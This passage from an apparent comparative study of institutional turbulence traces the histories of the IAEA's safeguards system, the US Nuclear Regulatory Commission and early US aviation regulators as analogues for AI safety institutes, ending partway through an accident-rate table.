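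Even good measurements leave some material unaccounted for. In a 1967 trial at an American reprocessing plant, the gap was less than 0.3 percent of the material handled. At a plant separating three tonnes of plutonium a year, a gap of 0.3 percent would be nine kilograms, and the agency assumes that eight are enough for a country's first bomb.

West Germany, Italy and Japan, whose industries mattered most, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve. Their inspection agreements came into force only in 1977. The table lists the main steps, with years counted from 1957.

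| Step | Year | Years after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards approved for one Japanese reactor | 1959 | 2 |
| General rules for small reactors | 1961 | 4 |
| First inspection | 1962 | 5 |
| System for reactors of every size | 1965 | 8 |
| Model agreement covering all peaceful nuclear material in a country | 1971 | 14 |
| Such agreements in force in Japan and five EURATOM countries | 1977 | 20 |
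| Additional Protocol, with wider access to look for secret work | 1997 | 40 |

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. In the 1971 agreement, for example, EURATOM's members got routine inspections confined to agreed points in declared plants, and in exchange accepted that the agency could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere if it had reason to. The agency had no occasion to demand one at an undeclared site for the next twenty years.

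### Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, contained more than 80 structures besides the reactors and related facilities under safeguards. Inspectors came twice a year, checked the declared fuel and found it in order. Iraq was also carrying out important parts of a secret weapons programme on the same site, behind a high earth bank. The programme had apparently begun in 1981.

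The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then gave IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. They found that Iraq had tried three methods of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) and had worked on a bomb design. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held one team in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents. By September 1994 inspectors had visited 151 sites and supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment.

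It is uncertain how close Iraq came to building a bomb. The head of the UN's special commission estimated in 1991 that it might have had enough material for a weapon within 12 to 18 months. A group of American, Russian, British and French weapon designers who read the captured documents the next year thought a first crude bomb was at least three years away.

In the agency's defence, its auditing had worked. The declared fuel was still there after the war, and the secret plants had used none of it. But the rules assumed that a cheat would divert declared material, and Iraq built a parallel programme instead. The agency also made a mistake within its own rules by basing the number of inspections on the fuel in each reactor rather than the total. Each reactor held less than the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the agency reckoned a bomb would need, but together they held more. In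 1995, documents revealed that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to seize all this fuel just after an inspection and turn it into a single weapon.

The board found Iraq in violation in July 1991, its first such finding against any country. Iraq, then a member of the board, cast the only vote against. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund in 1981, told the governors that inspectors could find hidden work only if they received intelligence from governments, could visit suspect sites at short notice, and had the Security Council's backing.

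### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The next test came within a year. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, all supposedly from one round of reprocessing in 1990. The agency's laboratory analyses pointed to several rounds. American satellite pictures also showed that North Korea had tried to disguise two buildings that looked like waste stores. Waste from them could have shown how much plutonium it had really made.

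Blix demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the board reported the breach to the Security Council. The council merely "invited" North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the programme and put off inspection of the two buildings for at least five years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

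Inspectors caught a false declaration within months, a clear improvement on detection in Iraq. Catching it did not change the final result, because the agency depends on the Security Council to enforce its findings.

The agency had meanwhile begun to rewrite its rules. It called the project "Programme 93 + 2" because it began in 1993 and was meant to produce proposals within two years. Several European governments complained that the plans were intrusive, and the board did not approve the resulting Additional Protocol until May 1997. Under the protocol, a country tells the agency more about its nuclear work, gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site, and opens some factories that hold no nuclear material, such as those that make enrichment equipment. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol.

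### Iran

Iran's case shows that the stronger methods were useful but depended on consent. Iran hid enrichment work for about 18 years, until an exile group publicly identified its plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then reconstructed much of the history, partly from uranium traces in samples taken on site, and in 2005 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection, including the measures in the Additional Protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month.

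The inspectors lost access to the bombed enrichment plants. At the end of 2025 they still could not verify what had happened to roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency had known the size of this stock quite accurately until the bombing started.

### Judging the long run

The agency has clearly survived. The Statute of 1956 is still its legal foundation, according to the Wilson Center's *The International Atomic Energy Agency Statute at Sixty*, and by 1995 the agency had nearly 2,300 staff.

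The agency has also gained a great deal of authority, mostly after something went wrong. Fischer notes that governments with large nuclear industries kept it at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and gave it more to do when things went badly. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program led to the Additional Protocol. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to treaties on early warning and emergency help, although nuclear safety is still mainly a national responsibility. The agency's role grew again during Russia's war in Ukraine, when it sent inspectors to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. One of its deputy heads said in an interview that it had never before kept inspectors at a power plant long-term, as quoted in *Read Rentetzi’s Roundtable Discussion in “Inspectors for Peace”* (Rentetzi, 2024).

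The agency's performance is harder to judge. President John F. Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, and today nine do. Fischer estimated in 1997 that about 50 countries had the necessary technology or could get it quickly, so most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Safeguards probably helped, because they gave each country some reason to believe that its neighbours were not building one.

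But it is very hard to tell how much of this restraint the agency produced. The United States protected many of the countries concerned and sometimes intervened directly. In the 1970s South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant under American pressure, although the agency had already drawn up safeguards for it. The agency's 2005 Nobel Peace Prize, which Neuneck (2023) mentions, is evidence of its reputation more than of its results.

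The agency's work on particular countries is better evidence. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme for a decade and Iran's for longer, and in both cases the first decisive information came from outside the agency. They did well once they had information and access. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the American search after the invasion confirmed that there was none.

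The agency seems effective at auditing what countries declare, but only moderately effective at finding what they hide. It failed completely at the first job Eisenhower gave it, serving as a bank for nuclear material, and that should count against it if the standard is the task its founders set. But the Statute included safeguards from the start, so the agency did not simply swap its purpose for an easier one.

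### Coding the IAEA

The table uses the same scheme as for the AI safety institutes and separates the formative period from what came later.

| | 1957–1967 | After 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | One full term, then a contested succession; no long vacancy | Long terms |
| Budget and staff | Steady growth | Further growth |
| Access | Shut out of most of Western Europe | Much wider from the 1970s; later lost in North Korea and at key sites in Iran |
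| Independence | Close control by the board; no known loss | No known loss |
| Mandate shift | Redirection from supplying material to technical aid and safeguards | Widening under the NPT and again in 1997 |
| First public failure | No inspection failure | Iraq, 1991 |
| Survival | Yes | Yes |
| Authority gained | Safeguards on reactors of every size | Safeguards on whole countries; no power to enforce |
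| Performance | Supply role failed; inspection barely tested | Strong on declared material, mixed on secret programmes |

The agency barely counts as turbulent. People who worked there remember a rough start, and Fischer calls it "shaky", yet the agency kept its first leader for a full term and never lost money or staff. I classify it as turbulent because its own main sponsor gave the work in Western Europe to a rival. I code this as a loss of access, although strictly speaking the agency never had that access and so could not lose it.

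The mandate entry also involves a judgment, because nobody formally cancelled the fuel bank. Member states left that part of the Statute unused and funded other work. The agency's lack of an early inspection failure is weak evidence that its inspections were good, because it had very few plants to inspect for most of its first decade.

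## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission before and after Three Mile Island

Unlike the IAEA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had plenty to inspect from the start, since it was responsible for more than 50 American power reactors when it opened in January 1975. Two months later, a fire nearly disabled the safety equipment at one of them, and in 1979 the core of another reactor partly melted.

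*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010) is the fullest short account of these years. Walker and Wellock were both NRC historians, so their account calls for the same kind of caution as Fischer's history of the IAEA, but they are blunt about the agency's mistakes.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), began in 1946 as the manager of the American nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress also told it to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The next year Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation might kill the new industry at birth.

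A reactor near Detroit soon showed how the two duties could conflict. In 1956 the AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to conclude that the proposed design could run safely. The AEC's chairman had already agreed to appear at the groundbreaking ceremony, and the AEC granted the construction permit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted because of a fault in the cooling system. No radiation escaped.

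In the 1960s, utilities ordered reactors faster than the AEC could review them. The licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold while the staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

The AEC's reputation for honesty suffered most from a dispute over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal supply. After some small-scale tests failed, the AEC rushed out interim rules in June 1971, partly to keep licensing on schedule. Public hearings on the rules took up 135 days and revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted them. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had evaded a new environmental law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry to stop expecting the AEC to fight its political battles, but he could not restore public trust.

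Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving promotion and research to a new energy agency and safety to the NRC. The NRC's supporters disagreed from the start about its purpose. Critics of nuclear power had demanded the split as a safety reform, which is how people now mainly remember it. But President Richard Nixon had asked for a separate licensing body after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted reactors approved faster.

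### Fire, dissent and a disputed study

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours. It damaged cables that controlled both the main equipment and the backup equipment meant to work if the main equipment failed.

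In February 1976 Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer who managed safety reviews, resigned and said on national television that the Indian Point plant near New York City was unsafe. Three engineers left General Electric's nuclear division the same month, also over safety. Another NRC engineer, Ronald Fluegge, resigned that October and accused the agency of dismissing known problems. The two NRC resignations, from a staff of more than 2,000, matter more as early warnings than as a loss of staff, because later inquiries made much the same complaint.

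The Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972, came out in final form in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that tried to calculate the chance of a severe accident using fault-tree analysis. The analyst starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling, works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could combine to cause it, and multiplies their probabilities. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000. But a single event can disable several systems, as the Browns Ferry fire did.

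The study concluded that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC replied that it had missed many possible routes to an accident and that its data did not support the comparisons in its executive summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The method was sounder than the summary. Longstreth and colleagues note that, according to later analysis, the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

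### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room instruments were confusing. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted.

The thick containment building around the reactor held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

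The NRC handled the emergency badly. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and reports of this alarmed nearby residents. The agency later found there was too little oxygen for an explosion. Over five days, about 144,000 people left the area.

The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators realised their mistake in time. Nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned of the incident. Walker and Wellock acknowledge that the agency had never properly collected or shared reports of such malfunctions.

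### What the inquiries found, and what changed

President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission concluded in October 1979 that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. It found that some senior staff still had the AEC's promotional attitude, and that the agency concentrated on licensing new plants at the expense of safety in existing ones. The plant's training had met the NRC's standards, but the commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

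The NRC hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to run a separate inquiry. He reported in January 1980 that the agency's problem was less bad management than a lack of management. Congress's audit office, the GAO, then compared eight investigations of the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important.

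Both Kemeny and Rogovin wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but removed Hendrie as chairman in December 1979, though Hendrie remained a commissioner. A reorganisation plan in 1980 gave the chairman clearer control of the staff and sole charge in an emergency. President Ronald Reagan made Hendrie chairman again for a few months in 1981.

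After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC expanded its new resident inspector programme so that at least two inspectors worked at every plant. It set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, promoted the use of simulators, and opened an office to study malfunctions across all plants. Utilities had to prepare evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. In 1987 the agency issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

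The utilities also began to police themselves, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO inspects each plant with teams of experienced staff from other plants. It keeps its ratings confidential but shares them among chief executives, so they know which plant is the worst. The utilities had a strong motive to take part, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants.

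J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the single most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. The accident was a focusing event, but the NRC already had most of the legal powers it needed and mainly changed how it used them.

### How well the plants have run since

American plants ran much better after the 1980s. In that decade they produced just over 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced running constantly at full power, compared with 68 percent in France and Japan and 74 percent in Germany. By 2000 American plants had begun to exceed 90 percent. According to INPO, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC's count of "significant events", those with serious implications for safety, fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997.

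No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Roughly 100 reactors running for 47 years add up to about 4,600 reactor-years without a meltdown. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 4,600 reactor-years, which would mean a meltdown about every 16 years among today's 94 reactors. The real risk is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes from the fall in smaller failures.

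It is hard to say how much of this improvement the NRC caused. INPO started within months of the accident and pressed for many of the same changes. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners earned more from every extra hour a plant ran. Unplanned shutdowns cost owners money, and much of what prevents them also makes a plant safer.

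The regulator probably deserves most credit for measures that no plant owner would have paid for on its own, such as evacuation planning and backup equipment that a plant may never use. It deserves less credit for the rise in output. I think it was one of the two or three main causes of the better safety record, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from INPO's.

### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had provided the missed warning in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through some six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

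The NRC had suspected cracks at plants of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision. The plant had scored well in the agency's published performance ratings until the discovery.

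This was close to the fault Kemeny had identified 23 years earlier, that the regulator gave too much weight to keeping plants running. The reactor did not fail, but it stayed closed for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of more than $5 million, its largest ever. Still, the case counts against the idea that the reforms after Three Mile Island had fixed the problem.

### Did the NRC make reactors nearly unbuildable?

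Many people in the industry make the opposite complaint, that the NRC made reactors safe partly by making them too slow and expensive to build. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a permit in 1956, received its operating licence in 1960 and cost about $39 million. Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973, received its licence in 1990 and cost over $6 billion. Per unit of generating capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much as Yankee Rowe, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

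After 1978, the NRC received no applications for construction permits for about three decades. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which entered commercial service in 2023, appears to be the first power reactor to have gone from application to operation entirely under the NRC. Vogtle's two new reactors used a combined licence, a reform meant to protect builders from the regulator changing its mind late. But the builders found they needed 180 small design changes, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

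People at existing plants complained too. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported in an industry-funded study that the NRC's approach was "negative and punitive", and 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed said the agency had retaliated when they did not do as it asked. In 1997, however, Congress's auditors accused the NRC of tolerating declining performance at some plants, and the NRC's own inspector general faulted it for strictly enforcing rules that mattered little to safety.

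The conflict peaked in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the 23-year-old agency's budget by a third. People at the NRC came to call the episode its "near-death experience". In 2000, the agency replaced its inspection system with one that ranks problems by how much risk they add. Both the industry and a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, praised the new system. The threat seems to have led to better inspections.

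Defenders of the NRC note that licensing began to slow before the agency existed. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) finds that construction permits took an average of 14 months if the AEC issued them before the 1971 court ruling, and 40 months if it was still reviewing the application when the ruling came. Defenders also note that orders for new reactors stopped before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. They point as well to the 28 new reactors that utilities had applied to build by 2010. The NRC had by then raised its budget from $669 million to more than $1 billion in five years to handle the work, but most of the projects collapsed, largely because shale gas had become cheap.

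Licensing delays may also have improved safety. Benson reports that a 1979 study by Linda Cohen traced most of them to serious safety questions that agency staff were trying to settle, rather than to legal manoeuvres by opponents. In Benson's own analysis, which allows for reactors' age and technical features, a review that took 1 percent longer was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents each month. The average review for an operating licence took 21 months before the disruption of 1971 and 46 months during it. Taken at face value, Benson's estimate implies that an increase of that size would be associated with about a quarter fewer incidents. Benson warns that the data cannot show that the longer reviews caused the difference, and the incidents were mostly minor.

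The criticism is therefore partly right. Changing rules and slow reviews raised costs, sometimes for little benefit, but market conditions would probably have ended most new construction in the 1980s anyway. The NRC did well at overseeing existing reactors but poorly at giving predictable decisions to companies that wanted to build new ones. That unpredictability also harmed safety, because utilities burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American nuclear power has.

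### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Both parties had come to support nuclear power by the early 2020s, and in 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities. The law cut fees for developers of advanced reactors, made hiring easier, and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, commits the agency to protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of the technology. This moves the NRC some way back towards the AEC's duty to promote the industry, though it does not restore that duty.

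President Donald Trump went much further. In February 2025 he signed an executive order putting the rules of independent agencies under White House review. In another order, in May, he accused the NRC of "throttling" nuclear power and told it to revise its rules wholesale within 18 months, set fixed deadlines for licensing and cut staff outside reactor licensing. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After the Three Mile Island meltdown, Carter had replaced Hendrie as chairman but left him on the commission.

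Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left the NRC in 16 months and only 59 had joined (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). This was a net loss of 451 from a workforce of somewhat under 3,000, and many of those who left were senior specialists. GAO (2026) reported in June that the NRC had carried out none of the previous year's nine priority recommendations, some of which concerned having enough knowledgeable staff to review licences.

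The NRC can no longer publish early drafts of its rules, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the White House now influences them. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* quotes one person familiar with the review process as saying its purpose was to leave "no daylight" between the White House and the agency. The NRC's new chairman, Ho Nieh, disputes the charge in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026), where he defends the agency's autonomy and argues that soaring demand for power requires faster licensing.

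Licensing has become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget. That review began in 2024, so the executive order cannot explain all of the gain. In autumn 2026 the agency approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee (Fletcher 2026, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*). It also issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, which was its third permit of the year for an advanced design (NRC 2026).

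The NRC is changing its rules on an unusual scale. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. A separate proposal would set defined thresholds for radiation doses, replacing the requirement that plants keep doses as low as they reasonably can. In October the NRC agreed to let applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had authorised, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). Applicants must still show that their designs meet the NRC's requirements.

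Two senior Democrats who oversee the agency's funding, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked in September whether anyone had assessed the combined effect on safety. In their letter, they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Reform still has support in Congress. The same month, a House committee unanimously approved six bills on matters such as licensing hearings, staffing and transparency (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*).

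An effective agency can still be disrupted after fifty years. The White House fired an NRC commissioner and reviewed the agency's rules even though the NRC had a founding statute, legal limits on dismissals and decades of good results. The same administration removed a director of the much younger US center and stopped it from publishing its assessments. In both cases, the disruption probably reflects the administration more than the agency's age or quality.

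The NRC's size and legal standing also meant that it could lose 510 people and still inspect 94 reactors and issue binding decisions, whereas a body of a few dozen would have ceased to exist. The effect of those losses on safety will take much longer to appear. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for years, and a weaker inspection programme would also find fewer of the problems that would reveal its weakness.

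### Coding the NRC

The table counts the formative period from 1975.

| | 1975–1985 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Five chairmen; one demoted in 1979 | Commissioner fired in 2025 |
| Budget and staff | Growth | Threat of a one-third budget cut in 1998; heavy staff losses in 2025–2026 |
| Access | Legal right to inspect plants and demand data | No known loss |
| Independence | No known loss | White House review of rules since 2025 |
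| Mandate shift | Separation from promotion at the founding | Widening in 2024 to include enabling nuclear energy |
| First public failure | Browns Ferry, 1975; Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| Survival | Yes | Yes |
| Authority gained | Much stricter use of existing powers; new rules on training and emergencies | Powers largely intact |
| Performance | Poor until 1979, then improving | Strong on existing reactors, with a serious lapse in 2002; weak on licensing new ones until recently |

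I count the NRC as turbulent because a president demoted its chairman and two official inquiries recommended abolishing its governing commission. The turbulence was narrower than at the US center, because the NRC kept its funding, staff and legal powers throughout, and the inquiries called for a stronger safety regulator.

Whether this case belongs in the turbulent group or the calm one depends on the starting date. I use 1975 because Congress then gave the NRC a new purpose and its own leaders. But the AEC's regulatory staff had done the same work from the mid-1950s until Congress broke up the agency about twenty years later, and the first ten of those years were fairly calm apart from the Detroit dispute. A reader who prefers the earlier date would have to move the case to the calm group.

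## Aviation regulators: repeated reorganisation and falling accident rates

The choice of starting date matters even more for the American aviation regulator than for the NRC. Congress and successive presidents have changed its name, legal form or place in the government five times since 1926, and each change could count as the end of one agency and the start of another. Flying became far safer over the same period. Much of the detail comes from the FAA's own historical chronology, which covers dates better than motives.

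### The Aeronautics Branch and its secret findings

The aviation industry asked for federal regulation. Its leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential until the government improved safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The historian Nick Komons, who wrote the FAA's *Bonfires to beacons* (1978), gave much of the credit for the resulting law to President Calvin Coolidge's political skill, in a passage reproduced in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*.

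The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing, promoting aviation and investigating accidents. The department set up an Aeronautics Branch for this work, so the branch had a dual mandate from the start. Its first head, William MacCracken, had helped to organise an air mail company and had been its lawyer. Only two of the branch's five main units were its own, and the other three sat in older bureaus, including the one that ran the lighthouses.

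The rules were in a worse state than the organisation. Various officials issued them with no central office to approve them, and some existed only in departmental letters. The law gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to make rules, but other officials had issued most of them, so a court might have refused to enforce them. The staff knew this but were too busy to fix it. A proper code took effect only in November 1937.

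According to Johnson, the branch also kept its accident findings secret until a 1931 crash ended the policy. TIME explained the secrecy as a way to protect airlines from bad publicity. In March of that year, an airliner lost a wing and crashed in Kansas, killing everyone aboard, including the football coach Knute Rockne. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, public pressure forced the branch to explain the crash. It blamed a design flaw and banned the model from passenger service until the flaw was fixed. In 1934 Congress required a public statement of probable cause after every accident that killed or seriously injured someone.

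By then the branch was short of money. In September 1933 it announced a 15 percent cut in the staff of its regulation service, put 14 aircraft into storage and halved the wattage of its rotating beacons. Airway development almost stopped for several years. In July 1934 the branch became the Bureau of Air Commerce, a name that reflected its existing rank.

### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

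On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting and four others. The bureau had to investigate an accident that its own radio beacons might have helped cause. It blamed the Weather Bureau's forecast, the pilot and TWA's ground staff.

A Senate committee under Royal Copeland then investigated the bureau. TIME's *Transport* column described five days of almost unanimous condemnation. A Senate investigator who had inspected 9,000 miles of airways found the weather observer near Charlottesville, Virginia, away and his wife at the post. She told the investigator that it looked cloudy from where she was sitting. Jay Mount, a former bureau official, testified that lights meaning "danger" at one airfield meant "safety" at another, and that the bureau had fired him after he told the committee.

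TWA's president said that the radio beam at Kansas City had been off while Cutting's plane was flying through fog above. He had an interest in blaming the bureau. The committee cleared the government employee who looked after the airway near the crash site, but its report of June 1936 still alleged that faulty navigation aids had caused the accident. Congress also concluded that the bureau worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to judge accidents objectively.

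Five major crashes occurred the following winter, during what TIME called the "grimmest two months in U. S. flying history". The bureau's director, Eugene Vidal, announced his resignation in February 1937, and two successors took office and left within 18 months.

Cutting's death was a focusing event, but Congress had other reasons to act. Senator Pat McCarran had introduced his first bill for a new aviation commission more than a year before the crash, and over 30 bills on the subject followed it. The airlines also lobbied for a new law that would regulate fares and protect existing airlines from new competitors by requiring a government certificate for every route.

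### The Air Safety Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 moved responsibility for aviation from the Commerce Department to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority with three independent parts. Five members made the rules and regulated fares and routes. An Administrator ran the airways and encouraged aviation. A three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents and recommended ways to prevent them, so the people who wrote the rules or maintained the beacons would no longer investigate crashes. The president could remove the board's members only for cause.

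The board lasted 22 months. TIME reported that President Franklin Roosevelt first filled only two of its three seats. By April 1940, he was complaining of friction within the board in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans* (Roosevelt, 1940). He also argued that the board was "helpless" to stop accidents from recurring because it could not write rules. He wanted investigators who could turn their findings into regulations at once. His opponents, who presented themselves as a "lobby to save lives", wanted to keep the board independent. The House voted against Roosevelt's reorganisation plan, but the Senate supported it by 46 to 34. Only a vote of both chambers could block the plan, so it took effect on 30 June.

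The reorganisation produced two bodies. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote safety rules, regulated the airlines' business and investigated accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) controlled air traffic, certified pilots and aircraft, and enforced the rules. Both belonged to the Commerce Department, but the CAB made its decisions independently.

The Air Safety Board's record looked excellent at the time. Scheduled domestic airlines had gone 17 months without a death when a crash in Virginia killed 25 people, two months after the board was abolished. In 1941 TIME's *Transport* column counted four fatal airline accidents since the abolition and reported that pilots and airlines blamed the reorganisation for at least some of them.

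The evidence for this is weak. The CAB attributed the Virginia crash to lightning. Before another crash, near Salt Lake City, a government radio beam had been faulty for three hours, and none of the four operators who were supposed to monitor it had noticed. That was serious negligence, but the Administrator had been responsible for navigation aids before the reorganisation too. Seventeen months is also a short time for distinguishing the effects of oversight from luck.

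Even so, the government closed a technical body whose results appeared excellent. The idea of separate investigators survived. In 1950 a House subcommittee held ten days of hearings on a bill about an air safety board (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Air Safety Board*, 1950), but Congress did not create one again until 1966.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the new agency

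The CAA was in poor condition by the mid-1950s. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, while the agency's budget had been flat or falling for several years. Its head, Frederick Lee, resigned amid criticism, and his successor died in September 1956 after less than a year in the post.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying under visual flight rules, which left pilots to see and avoid each other. Controllers kept apart only the aircraft flying on instruments. The FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Faster aircraft made the problem worse by giving pilots less time to react.

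After the collision, the CAA's budget for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in 1957. But reform had already begun. A House subcommittee had opened hearings on federal aviation policy five days before the crash, and President Dwight Eisenhower's adviser Edward Curtis was already studying the airways. In May 1957 Curtis warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended a single independent agency to manage civil and military needs.

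Congress first created a temporary board to develop new equipment. Then, in April and May 1958, two collisions between military jets and airliners killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a permanent agency the day after the second collision, and 33 senators were sponsoring it by the next day. Eisenhower signed the bill in August.

The Federal Aviation Agency took up its full duties on 31 December 1958. It absorbed the CAA and took over the CAB's power to write safety rules, and it could now regulate both military and civil use of the airspace. The FAA notes in its account of the handover that continuity was strong, with the last head of the CAA becoming the new agency's deputy head. The law also preserved the duty to promote civil aviation.

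On 1 April 1967 the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration and lost its independence, because Congress had placed it in the new Department of Transportation. The CAB's accident investigators moved on the same day to a separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). At first the department provided the board's administrative support, but a 1974 law made the board completely independent. The NTSB can only recommend changes, which was Roosevelt's complaint about the Air Safety Board, but it has lasted almost sixty years.

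### How far accident rates fell

The statistician Arnold Barnett points out in *Measure for Measure* that there is no single agreed measure of flying risk. The figures below are fatal accidents per billion miles flown by US airlines' aircraft. They come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, which covers only every fifth year before 1990.

| Years | Fatal accidents | Billions of aircraft-miles | Fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
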